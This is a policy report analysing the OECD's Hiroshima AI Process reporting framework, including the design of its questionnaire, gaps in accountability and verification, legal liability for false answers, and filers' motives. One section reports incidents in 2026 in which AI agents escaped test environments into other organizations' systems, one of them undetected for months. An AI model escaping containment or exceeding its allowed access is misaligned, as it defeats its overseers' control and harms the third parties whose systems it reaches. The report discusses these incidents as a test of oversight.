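| Length | 9 to 60 pages |
| Scope | 13 on the whole organization, 10 mixed, 1 mainly on a model |
| Perspective | 8 as a developer, 6 as a deployer, 10 mixed or other |
| Heavy use of links to outside pages | About a third |
| References to the filer's own earlier answers | About a third |

Based on these figures, if two of the 24 reports are picked at random, there is about a 16% chance that both filers wrote as developers or both as deployers. In most other pairs, at least one filer switches between roles or takes neither.

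In the annex, the seven American reports range from 10 to 60 pages and the nine Japanese ones from 10 to 18. Half of the reports have 17 pages or fewer. Length is a poor guide to content. TELUS Digital filed the second-longest report, at 43 pages, although it marked several parts as not applicable. MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees, wrote 22 pages, more than twice as many as Anthropic.

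### Where the differences come from

The answers have no fixed scope, mainly because of the form. Suppose a customer wants to know which of two companies tests its models more carefully. One describes months of red teaming on its best-known model, and the other describes a testing policy that applies to everything it builds. The first may have ten other models that it barely tests, and the second may apply its policy lightly. Both have answered the question, but the customer can't tell which is more careful. Either company could have fixed this with one sentence on which systems its answer covers, but version 1 of the form had no instruction to include one.

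Differences in filers' roles also make the reports hard to compare. When a developer writes that it reduces bias, it may mean that it changed the training data, while a deployer may mean that it checked a purchased chatbot's answers. Version 1 has no field for the filer's role. Bogen and colleagues found that some filers could not have answered certain questions well in any case. Small service providers often cannot see what their suppliers did, and companies that sell software to other businesses may have customers who control the data. A better form could let these filers show why they don't have the information.

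The reports vary in detail partly because the questions were open-ended and partly because companies answered them differently. Anthropic gave 33 pointer answers and Microsoft gave none, although both answered the same questions, so the wording of the questions cannot explain that difference. The open-ended wording helps explain why so many of the other answers are vague, since a general answer was enough to complete the form.

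The form uses terms it doesn't define. After talking to filers, Ema and colleagues proposed a shared glossary because organizations used words such as "safety" and "robustness" in different senses. "Incident" is probably the most important term to define, since Preferred Networks and Microsoft both reported on their incidents without explaining what they count as one.

Filers described their red teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores. Version 1 of the questionnaire has few questions that call for numbers, which partly explains the omission, but OpenAI and Microsoft volunteered figures, so some filers did have them.

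The filers bear more of the responsibility for mixing current practices with planned ones, because they know which of their own policies are in force and readers usually don't. The form could still have prompted them to separate the two, and KDDI's report does separate them for watermarks.

Even full answers can have little in common. Telephone companies and IT service firms wrote at length about committees, legal reviews and existing security rules, but little about risks specific to advanced AI. Small developers often described their testing in detail but were brief on governance, perhaps because they had few formal procedures to describe. Some of them also used the report to advertise. A telephone company may write three pages on governance where a start-up writes three sentences, and the difference may reflect the size of the two organizations more than how careful they are.

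### Less detail from the developers under most scrutiny

Bogen and colleagues write that companies under intense public scrutiny "may paradoxically provide less granular information", although they have the staff to provide more. By their account, some developers of foundation models wrote long reports about their governance but relied on their own published policies and were vague about how those policies work in practice. Others gave short, uniform answers that referred the reader to other documents. Small organizations, which had fewer documents to link to, more often answered directly in the form.

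The second pattern fits Anthropic's report closely but fits those of the other large developers much less well. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft each wrote at least 23 pages, more than the typical filer, and OpenAI and Microsoft included facts that few smaller filers could match. Because the finding is based on only a handful of companies and on the researchers' judgment of how specific the answers were, it is better evidence that large developers may be tempted to report this way than that they generally do.

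A company that files a thin report may still disclose far more in its system cards. But readers comparing several companies then have to search each one's documents for the right passage, work that the large developers could easily do for them.

### Would stricter questions have kept filers away?

The OECD had a reason to keep version 1 loose, because the organizations working with AI are as different as Google and Fayston Preparatory School. A detailed question about protecting model weights is essential for Google but probably meaningless for a school. If the OECD had written all 39 questions for companies like Google, the school might have given up, and so might consultants, telephone companies and small software firms.

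Some filers also saw the vagueness as an advantage. According to Ema and colleagues, it meant that organizations working with, for example, open-weight models or systems that look up documents before answering could take part.

However, Bogen and colleagues heard that vague questions could also discourage organizations from taking part, particularly small ones without policy staff. Deciding which models to cover, how much detail to give and whom to address may take filers longer than writing the answers. A clear question with five boxes to tick may be less work than an empty text field.

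A company with strong safeguards gains little from a report unless readers can see that its safeguards are better than a competitor's, while a company with gaps has good reason to prefer loose questions that make comparison difficult. So a company that objects to the burden of a stricter form may be right about the work involved, but it may also be worried about how it would look next to others.

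The conflict between participation and comparability is therefore serious mainly for technical questions that apply only to some filers. A school, a consultant and a cloud provider can all name the systems they are writing about, state whether they built or bought them, and mark which practices are in force. Leaving this information out of version 1 did not make organizations more likely to find the form approachable.

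### The design of version 2.0

When the OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire in May 2026, it mostly presented it as a simpler form for more kinds of organizations. The launch page lists four main changes: easier access for small and medium-sized firms, questions suited to the filer's role, a link to the OECD's catalogue of AI tools and metrics, and coverage of newer technology such as agents. Comparability is not on the list, although the OECD told the press that filers provide "comparable information". In November, OECD staff wrote that version 2.0 makes it easier to compare practices.

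Before the launch, organizations from seven countries tested the new form. They included model developers, deployers, and application developers, which build products around AI models. These three roles now appear at the top of the OECD questionnaire. Filers select every role that applies to them and can also state their organization's size.

Each question is labeled with the roles the OECD recommends it for. The OECD recommends 22 of the 31 numbered questions to deployers, who can skip, for example, those on secure test environments and the sources of training data. The two kinds of developers get nearly identical sets, so the labels mostly help organizations that only use AI.

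The 2026 questionnaire has fewer numbered questions than version 1 (31, down from 39) but more items in total. Its 43 lettered follow-ups bring the total to 74, compared with 56 in version 1 when its merged questions are counted separately. Many of the new items are quick to answer, and some appear only after a "yes", so a small firm may well finish sooner than before. It still has to write a fair amount about subjects such as how it decides to deploy a system and who is accountable for risk.

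Firms that operate in Europe may have already done some of the work. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (2026), a guest article by Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, describes how a French non-profit, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The centre found that 80% of the questions refer to requirements in the EU rules, and that 58% of those questions, or a little under half of the whole form, align at least partly. A large developer that has prepared evidence for the EU can reuse it for the OECD, but a small firm with few duties under the Act probably saves much less work.

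The 2026 questionnaire brings back tick boxes from the OECD's 2024 pilot draft, but has many more of them. The question on finding risks has boxes for 17 practices, including red teaming by outsiders, checks for vulnerable groups and tests in several languages.

The benefits of the 2026 questionnaire are clearest for questions about AI agents. Question 14 asks whether the filer develops or deploys agents and, if so, which controls it uses, such as limits on the agent's tools, human approval for sensitive actions, or logs of what the agent did. The OECD could therefore count the filers that have agents, which nobody could have done reliably from the 2025 reports. Other counts still depend on free text. For example, the form has no box for whether a filer assesses the risks of a whole system and not just its model, so the OECD's count of eight filers that do this includes only those that described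 it in their answers.

### One question in three questionnaires

The question about insider threats shows how the design has changed:

| Questionnaire | How the filer answers |
|---|---|
| Pilot draft (2024) | A yes/no box on whether it has a detection program, then a text field on how the program protects its most valuable secrets |
| Version 1 (2025) | The same yes/no question, but as the last of eight questions that share one text field |
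| Version 2.0 (2026) | Boxes for vetting staff, watching for unauthorized access, training, and procedures for raising the alarm; also a box for leaving the matter to suppliers, and "Other" |

In version 2.0 the question has its own heading, so an omission like the one in TELUS's report is much easier to see. The checkboxes also distinguish a company that vets its staff and monitors access from one that only trains people. On version 1, the OECD's 2025 form, both could have written "yes". A small firm that rents its computing power can now truthfully tick that its supplier handles the problem, which was not an option in version 1.

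The boxes also have drawbacks. The training box covers general cybersecurity lessons, so a company whose only measure is a yearly course on suspicious emails can tick it. There is no box for having no measures. The introduction to this group of questions also lets companies describe their overall approach under "Other" instead of using the boxes, so a company can still write one general paragraph about security. An analyst who counts the boxes would then not know whether the company lacks the listed measures or chose not to tick them.

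### What a tick means

Several of the new questions use the word "any". The boxes on privacy apply to any AI technology that the filer develops or deploys, and the boxes on public documents apply to any of its AI products. A company that publishes red-teaming results for one of its 50 AI products can therefore truthfully tick the same box as a company that publishes them for all 50. The answers look more alike than they did in version 1, but the reader knows no more about how much of each company's work they cover. This could even mislead readers, who could at least see when a written answer was vague.

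Companies can also tick some boxes for doing very little. Question 9.A, on safeguards for the lawful use of training data, includes a box for cleaning data or turning it into tokens "as part of a transformative data preparation process". Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models work with, so every developer of such models produces them. "Transformative" is a term from American copyright law that AI companies use to defend themselves when authors and publishers sue. Another box is for retaining an intellectual property lawyer. There is no box for paying rights holders for a license. KDDI reported in 2025 that its subsidiary ELYZA signs such agreements, and it would have to put this under "Other".

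Two of the questions each ask about two things, so a single "yes" has to cover both. Question 15 asks whether the company publishes reports on its systems' abilities and limits, and whether people without technical knowledge can understand them. If a company publishes good reports that are too technical for those readers, both "yes" and "no" are misleading. Question 20 asks whether the company publishes statistics on AI use and whether it takes part in international efforts to collect them.

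### Which problems the redesign solves

Version 2.0 does something about each of the six causes, but it comes close to removing only the confusion over perspective:

| Cause | What version 2.0 adds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| No fixed scope | A few requests to distinguish between types of system | A list of the models or products that the answers cover |
| No fixed perspective | A field for the filer's role, with definitions | Separate answers from companies that have several roles |
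| Open questions | Boxes on most subjects, usually with text | A rule that filers have to use the boxes |
| Undefined terms | Definitions of red teaming and AI agents | Definitions of "incident", "safety" and "robustness" |
| Few numbers | Fields for naming the tools and metrics in use | The results that the metrics gave |
| Current and planned practices mixed | A "not currently implemented" box for agent controls, and a prompt about planned ways of telling users that they are dealing with AI | The same distinction for every other practice |

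The role field works well for organizations with one role. But a company like Microsoft trains models, builds products on them and uses them internally, so it can select all three roles and then answer each question once. The reader still doesn't know which role a given sentence is about.

The redesign also improved some questions. The one on classifying risks now has a box for safeguards that start at a capability threshold, with weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous autonomy as examples. If Anthropic had answered this question in 2025, readers would have learned more from one tick than from its one-sentence pointer. In a follow-up, filers explain how they decide that a severe risk has become unreasonable, and those without formal thresholds can describe their decision process instead.

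Bogen and colleagues had suggested seven points that a good answer about risk might cover, and the new form has a question or box for at least four of them:

- the kinds of harm that the filer considers;
- who can make decisions about serious risks;
- where in a system's life the checks take place;
- whether the board oversees them.

The researchers also proposed a question about whether safety teams are independent of product teams and commercial pressure, but the form doesn't include one. The answer would be useful because a safety team that reports to the head of a product may find it hard to delay the product's launch.

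Some of the changes do not make the reports more informative. In version 1, filers were asked how often they review their security measures, and KDDI gave a usable answer, at least once a year. In version 2.0, filers tick a box to say they do so "regularly". A later question covers how often they review their risk management as a whole, but readers may no longer learn how often they review security in particular. The only sum of money in the form is an optional estimate of the filer's compliance costs.

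Version 1 also asked directly whether the filer publicly reports information about incidents. Version 2.0 has a box for sharing "relevant information" publicly, under a question that covers risks, incidents and vulnerabilities together. A filer that publishes research on vulnerabilities but never discloses an incident can tick it. Filers can specify the kind of information in a text field, but readers again depend on them to do so carefully. The loss of the direct question is considerable because sharing information about incidents is the main subject of Action 4 of the Code.

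The 2026 questionnaire also formally allows answers that link to other documents. On training data, filers tick how they share information and then link to whatever is public. Bogen and colleagues had instead recommended that filers answer in the form itself, even if they had to copy text from elsewhere, and briefly explain every link. The OECD could have followed this advice without adding much work for small firms, which tend to have fewer pages to link to.

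The second round offers some evidence that a more structured questionnaire does not deter filers. It drew more reports than the first, and Fayston Preparatory School, Google and Microsoft all filed again. However, many of the new filers were French firms that joined during France's presidency, which may explain part of the increase. It is also unclear whether the new questions deterred any of the filers that have not returned. Still, the school's return suggests that the OECD could add a few more precise questions without losing its smallest filers.

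The redesign also made it harder to compare an organization's reports over time, because the questions changed between 2025 and 2026. If a company wrote a paragraph about vetting its staff in 2026 and nothing in 2025, it may have introduced vetting, or it may have already vetted staff and mentioned it only because the new form had a box for it. Bogen and colleagues had recommended a stable core of questions with separate parts that the OECD could update. Version 2.0 could become that core if the OECD keeps most of it unchanged in 2027.

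Readers also need a way to find reports from similar organizations. The researchers suggested filters for the filer's type and size and for particular questions. Version 2.0 collects the filer's role and, if the filer agrees, its size, but the OECD's *Browse Reports* page only lets visitors search by keyword, country and reporting period. A small company that wants to see how other small deployers control their agents has to open the reports one by one.

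## Who checks the reports and what follows from a false or empty one

The OECD states that the framework promotes accountability. Organizations often use that word loosely to mean openness or good intentions, while political scientists tend to use it more strictly. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

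Bovens argues that publishing information is not enough for accountability, because nobody in particular has to scrutinize it. The actor must also face possible consequences, or it is only providing information without committing itself to anything. These consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and can be imposed by someone other than the body that questions the actor. Many audit offices, for example, can expose waste but leave it to parliament to act. So the framework could create accountability without the OECD having power to fine companies, if someone asked hard questions and governments, customers or newspapers acted on the answers.

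Of the four steps, the framework does best on explanation, since the public can now read 60 reports. Bovens accepts that an actor can impose the obligation to explain on itself, so the obligation can exist even though the framework is voluntary. But it is weak if an organization can stop reporting whenever it likes, and nine of the first 25 filers have not filed again.

The reports also describe much more than they justify. Most of the OECD's questions are about general practice, whereas giving an account usually means explaining something one has done, especially when it went wrong. Google, for example, described the council that reviews its models but did not explain any of the council's decisions.

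### What the OECD checks

The OECD has declined in writing to serve as the forum, though it is the obvious candidate because it runs the framework and receives the answers. In the disclaimer above its list of reports, it says that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before publishing them. The Secretariat's formal checks could confirm that Anthropic's 33 pointer answers of 2025 led to a working page, but not that the page answered the questions.

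The OECD has the right to request unpublished supporting information, such as the results of OpenAI's yearly security audit. That information stays private, so outsiders can't tell whether the OECD has ever asked for any.

The OECD has understandable reasons for not verifying the reports. To do so properly, it would need technical staff and access to company records, which it has no legal power to demand. If it vouched for a report that turned out to be false, it would damage its own reputation. But it could do a lot without a full audit. A careful reader with no inside knowledge could have told OpenAI that its answer on joint safety research referred to the wrong passage, or asked Preferred Networks which of its conflicting answers on red teaming was right.

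### What the brand certifies

The OECD says the HAIP Brand represents "a global commitment to transparency, accountability, and trustworthy practices", but a listing shows only that the organization committed to the Code and completed the form.

Ema and colleagues suggested letting filers use a HAIP logo to show that they take part. This would make the framework better known, but an emblem full of G7 symbols beside a company's name looks a lot like a seal of approval. The OECD is open about how little it certifies, but people who see a logo rarely read the disclaimer that goes with it, and this logo would appear on company websites and sales brochures, away from the OECD's explanation.

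### The dispute over scoring

Ema and colleagues also drafted a scoring system for outsiders to judge the reports. When they presented it at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, several participants strongly objected. They feared that simplistic rankings would distort incentives, discourage organizations from taking part, and lead companies to write reports to look good instead of to inform. Some of the organizations also felt that publishing even a modest report deserved praise. The researchers largely accepted these objections and concluded that the framework should recognize effort, and that evaluations should be qualitative and take account of each organization's circumstances.

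The objections to a single league table are strong. A scorer who gave a point for every safeguard mentioned would put TELUS Digital, which listed ten kinds of ordinary software testing, above a company that described one good test of its model. Google and a preparatory school are too different to rank sensibly on the same scale. Because filing is voluntary, a company that expects a low score can choose not to file, which leaves the public with less information.

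Bogen and colleagues point out that careful companies have less reason to file if readers can't tell them from the rest, so not comparing reports may also discourage participation. Recognizing effort also gives a report made up mostly of links the same credit as one with 60 pages of answers. The objectors in Tokyo may well have been sincere, but organizations that file reports have an interest in not being graded.

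Scoring the answers rather than the company's safety would resolve much of the disagreement. A reader can judge whether an answer addresses the question, names the systems it covers, and separates current practices from plans. Anthropic would have learned from such a score in 2025 that most of its answers needed more detail, without any implication that its models were more dangerous than Microsoft's. The only effect on incentives would be to encourage filers to write clearer answers.

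The OECD could also do this before someone else does it badly. The reports are public, and version 2.0 has checkboxes that anyone can count by company. A table of those counts would take an afternoon to produce and would be the kind of crude ranking that the participants in Tokyo feared.

### Outside judges

In its summer 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, counted filing a report as one indicator of how well a company shares information. It is less clear whether the graders used what the reports contain. The institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists "No information found" for Google DeepMind's framework for reporting serious incidents, although Google had answered the OECD's question on sharing information about incidents seven months earlier. The institute may have missed the answer, or may have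 decided that the few channels and one linked example it gave did not amount to a framework.

The grades do not seem to depend much on the reports either. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic again received the highest overall grade, although its only Hiroshima report at the time was among the thinnest. Meta, which has never filed, rose from sixth place to fourth. Two other developers without a report did badly; xAI fell to seventh and Mistral came last. The grades also cover technical research, governance and much else, so there is no reason to expect them to match the reports closely.

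Civil society groups have mostly used the reports to argue about policy. In June 2025 the Center for AI and Digital Policy called the reports a meaningful step towards public accountability. It also warned that voluntary commitments would not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights, and urged the G7 to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable rules. Its argument did not depend on the contents of any particular report.

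Because the G7 governments asked for the monitoring, they could act as the forum themselves. In December 2025 their digital ministers, meeting in Montréal, credited the framework with "reinforcing accountability" and asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand. That request was sensible, but a government could also write to a company in its own country and ask why it had answered a question about security in one sentence, which no G7 government is known to have done.

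Investors may become more interested in the reports. The OECD's *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?*, from autumn 2026, describes investors as starting to treat trustworthy AI as a material business factor. But no investor, journalist or civil society group is yet known to have used a report to challenge the organization that filed it. Investors often raise concerns in private, so some challenges may have gone unnoticed.

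One reason for the silence may be that the reports contain few statements specific enough to be proved wrong. Anthropic, for example, does say that it publishes a system card or an addendum with each model release, and a journalist could test that in an hour by comparing its lists of models and system cards. Nobody could check OpenAI's assurance that red teaming "often" leads to further safety work in this way.

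### What the OECD can do to a filer

The only penalty in the OECD's rules is removal from the HAIP Brand page. The OECD lists four grounds for delisting an organization:

- it turns out not to be based in an eligible jurisdiction;
- it has not completed the form in over a year;
- it misses the deadline for an extra submission that the OECD requested;
- it acted in a way that is not in line with its report, or gave information that was not accurate to the best of its knowledge.

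The last ground covers a company's conduct as well as its wording, so a company that describes a safeguard and then drops it could lose its listing. But the OECD's FAQ does not explain who would investigate, how an outsider could complain, or whether the company could defend itself. The OECD would probably learn of a false answer only from a whistleblower or the press.

The rules have quite different effects on different kinds of failure:

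| What the organization does | Penalty under the OECD's rules |
|---|---|
| Gives a vague answer | None |
| Makes an honest mistake | None |
| Knowingly gives a false answer | Possible delisting |
| Acts against what it reported | Possible delisting |
| Files no new report for over a year | Possible delisting |
| Never files, even after publicly pledging to | None |

It is hard to show that a company has broken a promise of "routine" security reviews, but easier if it has committed to a review every year. Companies that don't file at all take the least risk. Meta has never been listed, so it has no listing to lose, and Mistral faces no penalty for its unfulfilled pledge of May 2026.

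The OECD is not known to have delisted any company. Enforcing the yearly deadline would have been awkward in the spring of 2026, when most of the first filers were overdue but version 2.0 of the form was not yet open. That difficulty does not apply to Amazon, whose report passed the 12-month mark at the end of October, five months after the new form became available. Delisting would do a company little harm anyway. The OECD's register still shows the old reports of all nine filers that have not filed again, so a company removed from the brand page might keep its report on the same website.

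### Whether a false answer could break the law

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company for a statement, even a voluntary one, that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. For example, it took action against dozens of companies that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, a former voluntary arrangement for sending personal data from the EU to the US, in which companies declared that they followed a set of privacy principles.

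By the same logic, a false answer about privacy is probably the most likely to cause trouble. Someone might choose a chatbot because its developer promises not to train on conversations. It would be much harder to show that a false answer about insider threats had influenced a consumer, and few consumers have heard of the reports.

Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company that advertises that it is bound by a code of conduct and then breaks it may be misleading consumers, but only if the commitment is firm and verifiable. Much of the Hiroshima Code would fail that test. For example, a company cannot easily break a provision under which it is only "encouraged" to have appropriate safeguards.

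Investors also have some protection, because American securities fraud law covers more than official filings. A listed company such as Microsoft or Salesforce could in principle face a claim over a false answer in its report. The claimant would generally have to show that the answer mattered to investors and that the company knew it was false or was reckless about it. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined two investment advisers over false claims about their use of AI, some of which they had made on their websites. Courts usually reject claims based on vaguely optimistic statements, so a lawyer reviewing a draft report has good reason to replace "every year" with "regularly".

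For the leading developers, California's SB 53 may offer a more direct route to penalizing false statements. Since 1 January 2026 it has prohibited them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, or about how they manage those risks. The prohibition extends beyond the documents the law requires, so it could plausibly cover an answer in a 2026 Hiroshima report. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can bring a case.

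No authority or investor is known to have pursued any of these claims over a report. The obstacles are practical as well as legal, because an outsider would first need evidence that an answer was false.

### Disclosures that the law requires

Public companies in the United States must describe their most significant risks in an annual form called the 10-K. False or incomplete filings can lead to action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), private lawsuits or criminal charges. In fiscal year 2024 the SEC brought 583 enforcement actions on all subjects, with $8.2 billion in financial remedies.

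*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) covers a search of more than 30,000 of these filings, from over 7,000 companies, for mentions of AI. The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024, but companies averaged only 2.7 sentences on AI risks in 2024. The researchers read filings from 50 companies more closely and found that many statements were generic or gave little detail on what the company was doing about the risk.

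So liability gets companies to disclose risks, but not necessarily to say much about them. Earlier research similarly found that companies often played down climate and cybersecurity risks until regulators stepped in. After the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity, companies wrote more about it, but researchers still disagree about whether the quality improved. The SEC then standardized those disclosures in 2023, much as the OECD did with the boxes in version 2.0.

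The 10-K also has a narrower purpose, which is to inform investors, so companies cover harm to other people mainly when it could cost the company money or damage its reputation. The OECD asks better questions for someone worried about the effects of AI on society, but what a company says in a 10-K carries more legal weight.

Other laws apply specifically to developers of the most advanced models. The EU's AI Act requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. A code of practice sets out how they can comply. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, developers that have signed the code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Anthropic explains that California's SB 53 requires developers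 to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. They must also report certain incidents to the state.

| Disclosure | Who receives it | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima report | The public | Delisting |
| 10-K | The SEC and the public | SEC action, lawsuits, criminal charges |
| Incident report under EU rules | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
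| Risk framework under SB 53 | The public | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Incident report under SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation |

Anyone can read a Hiroshima report, but no authority has to act on it. Incident reports, which the public does not normally see, go to authorities that can ask questions and impose penalties.

Filing a Hiroshima report does not fulfil any of these duties. The OECD states in its disclaimer that participation should not be treated as compliance with other frameworks or as equivalent to them. A developer can reuse the same evidence, but it must still give each authority what the law requires. On its commitments page, Anthropic separates the framework it wrote to comply with SB 53 from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls voluntary. It lists the Hiroshima Code among the related commitments.

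### The agents that left their test environments

The reports can be tested against incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026. Each company said that AI agents had got out of test environments and into other organizations' systems. TechTarget dates OpenAI's disclosure to 21 July and Anthropic's to 30 July. The OECD published new reports from both companies on 2 October, so a reader might expect them to mention the incidents.

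The dates make that unlikely in Anthropic's case. The OECD's register lists Anthropic's report under the second quarter of 2026, which ended a month before the disclosure, so the company had probably already submitted it. The rules did not require an update before publication. A reader who opened the report in October could easily have taken it for a current account of how Anthropic contains its agents.

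OpenAI's report is listed under the third quarter, so the company may have submitted it after it disclosed the incidents. It is unclear whether the report mentions them. OpenAI could have completed the form without mentioning them, because version 2.0 lets a company tick a box to say it shares information about incidents, without describing any.

One of Anthropic's incidents went undetected for months. Every filer promises that its report is accurate, but a company that has not noticed an incident can truthfully report that it knows of none, so the promise is easiest to keep for companies with poor monitoring.

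The OECD has recorded the incidents in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which tracks such events worldwide, under the entry *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026). Its December 2026 blog post, *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, also starts from them. The OECD could compare the monitor with each new report, then use its right to request an extra submission to ask how a company had changed its controls. This would take very little effort and would bring the framework closer to the questioning Bovens had in mind. There is no public sign that the OECD has done this.

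Such questions would be most useful where the law leaves gaps. Developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before release, as Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, another state law on advanced AI, cover some of the risks of this internal use. But The Next Web describes a case that fits none of the EU code's categories cleanly, in which OpenAI's agents filled a dormant wiki with posts. The case involved no obvious security breach or measurable harm, but it could still reveal a good deal about how the agents behave. OpenAI says there is no clear standard for reporting misalignment and has promised its own disclosure framework. The OECD could add a question about such cases without waiting for a new law.

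### Disclosing audits

After the disclosures of July and August, the American law firm Lowenstein Sandler thought the emerging legal questions were about how organizations would establish authority, attribution, accountability and evidence when an agent affects outside systems. A Hiroshima report is weak evidence on these points because it contains only the filer's own description of its controls.

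Bogen and colleagues propose that filers state whether anyone independent has audited any part of their report and, if so, who did it, when, and what they found. Readers could then distinguish independently checked claims from those that rest on the filer's word alone. The proposal would not require an audit, so a firm with five employees could write "none".

Some companies already come close. TELUS named the privacy standard that an outside body used to assess its chatbot. OpenAI's answer would have been much more useful with two more sentences on what its security auditors found.

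Audits have limits. The company usually chooses and pays the auditor and decides what the audit covers. A security audit may confirm that staff follow the company's procedures without showing whether a model is dangerous or an agent could escape. A filer could also summarize the findings selectively, and the OECD would not check the summary. But if the filer had to name the auditor, at least one outsider would know what the audit had found and would risk its reputation if the published version was wrong.

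## Why organizations report and whether it changes their conduct

Filing a report takes work and carries a small legal risk, and a company loses nothing by not filing. To find out why companies file anyway, Ema and colleagues interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 filers in April and May 2025. Seven of the companies are Japanese (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank) and four are American (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce).

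The researchers interviewed each company online for 30 to 45 minutes, usually speaking with one or two people who had drafted its answers. They promised anonymity and asked interviewees to speak for themselves, not for their employers. This probably made the interviewees more candid. But some companies shared a session because of scheduling problems, and people may be less open about their employer's weaknesses when a competitor is listening.

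All 11 companies are large. The researchers also contacted the other eight early filers but could not interview them in time. Those eight included all five organizations with fewer than 250 employees, so the interviews provide no evidence about why a school or a tiny consulting firm would file. Anthropic, another of the eight, took part later, and Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) thank it along with the original 11 in *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework*. By the time the framework launched, all 12 companies had promised to file, according to the list of 13 in Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*.

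### Whom the companies wrote for

The interviews revealed five audiences, each with its own motive:

| Audience | What the company hoped to gain |
|---|---|
| International bodies (the G7 and the OECD) | Visibility in AI governance, and a way to show that it follows international norms |
| Governments and regulators | Trust, and influence on future rules |
| Business customers and technical partners | Clear contracts and clarity about who answers for which risks |
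| The public, including shareholders and students looking for jobs | Trust and a better brand |
| Its own employees | Agreement on, and awareness of, how the company governs AI |

Ema and colleagues found that companies varied widely in which audiences they emphasized, but did not count how many wrote for each. These motives may help explain why the reports are so uneven. A business customer needs details about testing before it can rely on a supplier. A company that mainly wants the G7 to see it taking part gets most of what it wants from any complete report, because the OECD lists thin and detailed reports in the same way.

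Some filers have also given their reasons publicly. The University of Tokyo's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* (2026) summarizes talks of about a minute each that eight of them gave at an event in Tokyo in November 2025. NEC expected the framework to match future Japanese policy and wanted industry to have a say while governments were still designing it. ABEJA, a small AI company, said an invitation from Arisa Ema, the lead researcher, had prompted it to file.

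Ema and colleagues are not neutral observers, because they recruit filers, wrote a handbook for them and have proposed a publicity campaign for the framework. They had no obvious reason to prefer one motive to another, so their findings on motives are still useful, but their findings on benefits need more caution.

### Business groups and Salesforce

Business groups like the framework partly because it is voluntary. Business at OECD represents industry in the OECD's discussions, and its members would bear the cost of stricter rules. Its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025), issued the day before the first filing deadline, called the framework a "promising potential tool" for coherent AI governance and stressed that organizations share information at their own discretion. It also called for regulatory interoperability, meaning that different countries'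 rules should be compatible enough for a company to reuse its compliance work.

Salesforce, which sells business software and AI agents, makes the more ambitious argument that transparency is becoming a competitive advantage. *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (Goldman, 2026), by Paula Goldman, the company's chief ethical and humane use officer, describes conflicting national rules as a major obstacle to responsible AI and says companies need a common framework. An earlier Salesforce post, *Building a responsible AI future*, says large customers demand trust and responsibility when they adopt AI. If so, a company that can show how it manages risk should win business from one that cannot.

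Salesforce is an interested party too. It has filed twice, contributed to version 2.0 and would save money if governments agreed on one set of questions. The World Economic Forum (2025), a member of the framework's partner network, similarly says voluntary reporting can improve competitiveness and reputation, and Infosys advertised its own report as a sign of leadership.

The argument is plausible, but it works only if customers read the reports and can tell good ones from poor ones. Companies that expect to gain from their reports should therefore welcome comparison, yet several participants at the Tokyo meeting in June 2025 objected strongly to scoring. There is also no public record of a company winning a contract because of its report.

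### Changes inside the company

Writing a report could change a company's conduct, even if no outsider read it, by making people inside the company work differently. Better coordination is the best-supported effect. Fujitsu's coordinator described bringing together research, ethics, quality and security departments and overseas offices, which disagreed about what mattered most. Rakuten said that people who had worked on AI separately gained a shared understanding of what the company was doing. Several filers told the OECD that the work had clarified roles and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams.

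These accounts all come from the organizations that filed reports, often from the person who ran the project. They agree with one another and are plausible, because no one person can answer questions on copyright, insider threats and watermarks. But nobody has checked whether the new contacts lasted, or whether they led anyone to handle an AI system differently. Ema and colleagues also report that some coordinators struggled to convince coworkers that reporting mattered, and that Japanese companies in particular had trouble getting internal approval.

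Answering the questions can also expose gaps. ABEJA's representative, who had been solely responsible for AI governance there since 2020, said that some difficult questions made him notice things he had overlooked, though he did not name them. Rakuten, by contrast, found that it could adapt many of its existing IT controls to AI.

How much a company learns from reporting depends on how it writes the report. KDDI put its own name into the questions and had ChatGPT and similar tools draft answers from material the company had already published. Staff then checked the drafts with colleagues. This saved the coordinator a lot of work, but a draft that starts from what the company already says about itself is less likely to reveal a missing safeguard than asking the security team what it does.

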